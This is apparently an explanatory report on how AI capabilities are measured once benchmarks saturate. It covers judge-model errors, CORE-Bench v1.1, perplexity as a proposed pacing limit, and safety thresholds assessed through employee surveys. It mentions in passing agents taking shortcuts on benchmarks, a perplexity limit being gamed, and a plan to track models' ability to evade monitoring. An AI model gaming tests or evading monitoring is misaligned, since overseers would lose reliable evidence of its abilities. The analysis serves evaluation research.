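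The method did no better than the simple assumption in four periods, three of them in mathematics. The worst was early 2025, when the judge underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If the scale works like the Rasch model, one of these models expected to solve half of a set of hard problems would have solved about 90% or more. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so unfamiliar long answers were not the whole cause.

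Transcripts are therefore most useful for comparing models built in similar ways. They are least reliable when a new kind of training changes what a good solution looks like, which is also when developers and governments most need a warning.

### Measuring more than accuracy

Even if two models get the same questions right, one may cost ten times as much to run or fail more often on a second try. CORE-Bench Hard shows how much there is to measure after accuracy stops being informative. In this benchmark, an AI agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) has to reproduce the results of published research from the original code. Once agents had nearly mastered it, researchers in June 2026 kept using the benchmark and examined six other things:

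- whether agents took shortcuts;
- whether they could do similar tasks outside the original set;
- how efficiently they worked;
- how reliable they were;
- how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps;
- how much they helped people.

More capable agents had also exposed flaws in the test that weaker ones had not. The researchers corrected these flaws in a new version, CORE-Bench v1.1. Accuracy was saturated on v1.1 too, but it could still distinguish models and scaffolds by efficiency and reliability.

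The researchers measured the benefit to people with a small randomised experiment in which participants reproduced research results with or without an agent. Those with an agent were about twice as fast. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent reached the time limit before they were complete. This kind of result has a direct practical meaning that another point of accuracy lacks. It is also much harder to obtain, because every comparison needs human participants, and people get better at using agents over time.

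Stricter scoring can keep a test useful without new questions. On GDP.pdf, a test of working with long professional documents, a model passes a task only if it meets every one of about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 51% of the tasks. Requiring correct answers on repeated tries has a similar effect. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were one point apart on a single try but 6.6 points apart when they had to get whole families of questions right every time.

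Which of these measures matters depends on the user. A company that checks every answer anyway may do best with a cheap model that occasionally fails, while a hospital would probably pay more for consistency. There may be no overall winner, which makes models harder to rank on a leaderboard but is often a more accurate description of them.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed going back to one of the oldest measures of a language model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are on text that the model hasn't seen:

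perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave each token that actually came next. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The natural logarithm of perplexity is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

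Measuring perplexity doesn't require exam questions, an answer key or judges. Perplexity also has no perfect score where models can bunch together. But text is never completely predictable, so perplexity must have a lower limit, and nobody knows what that limit is.

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity results for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. OpenAI measured perplexity on a sample of its own code, which other companies can't use to check the results or compare their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure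 of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

The same data show perplexity's main weakness as a measure. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart and reasoning models greatly raised mathematics scores in between. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

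Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity, among other limits, until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that the loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

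Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

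Kaplan also warns that a developer could make a model's perplexity look worse while barely reducing its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

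The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

These objections are stronger against using perplexity as a limit than against using it as a measurement. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and admits that it misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its weaknesses, as one part of a wider system. Perplexity measured on one fixed sample of text works well for tracking the pretraining of one company's models, but it can't replace tests of the finished models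 that people use.

### When a safety decision depends on a saturated test

Several AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. A benchmark of easier tasks can help show that a model is still below that level, because a model that fails most of them probably can't do the dangerous one. A score near the ceiling no longer provides that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached the level either, since the dangerous task may be much harder than the test.

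One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy was whether a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic said that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for this ability, so they could no longer help to rule it out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

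A survey of employees is a much weaker basis for such a decision than a test that the model clearly fails. The respondents worked for the company whose product they were judging, and outsiders can't repeat their assessment. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, about one in six employees could have held the opposite view without any of them appearing in it. The respondents may well have been right, though, because people who use a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss.

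Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview on a combined scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that the company linked internal and public benchmarks as Ho and colleagues had proposed, so that it could compare the model with earlier ones even though no single test covered them all. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a commentary on the results, argues that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

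A jump of that size is a good reason to test a model more carefully, but the scale can't show which threshold the model has crossed. Two models with the same overall score may differ in their ability to plan research or find security flaws.
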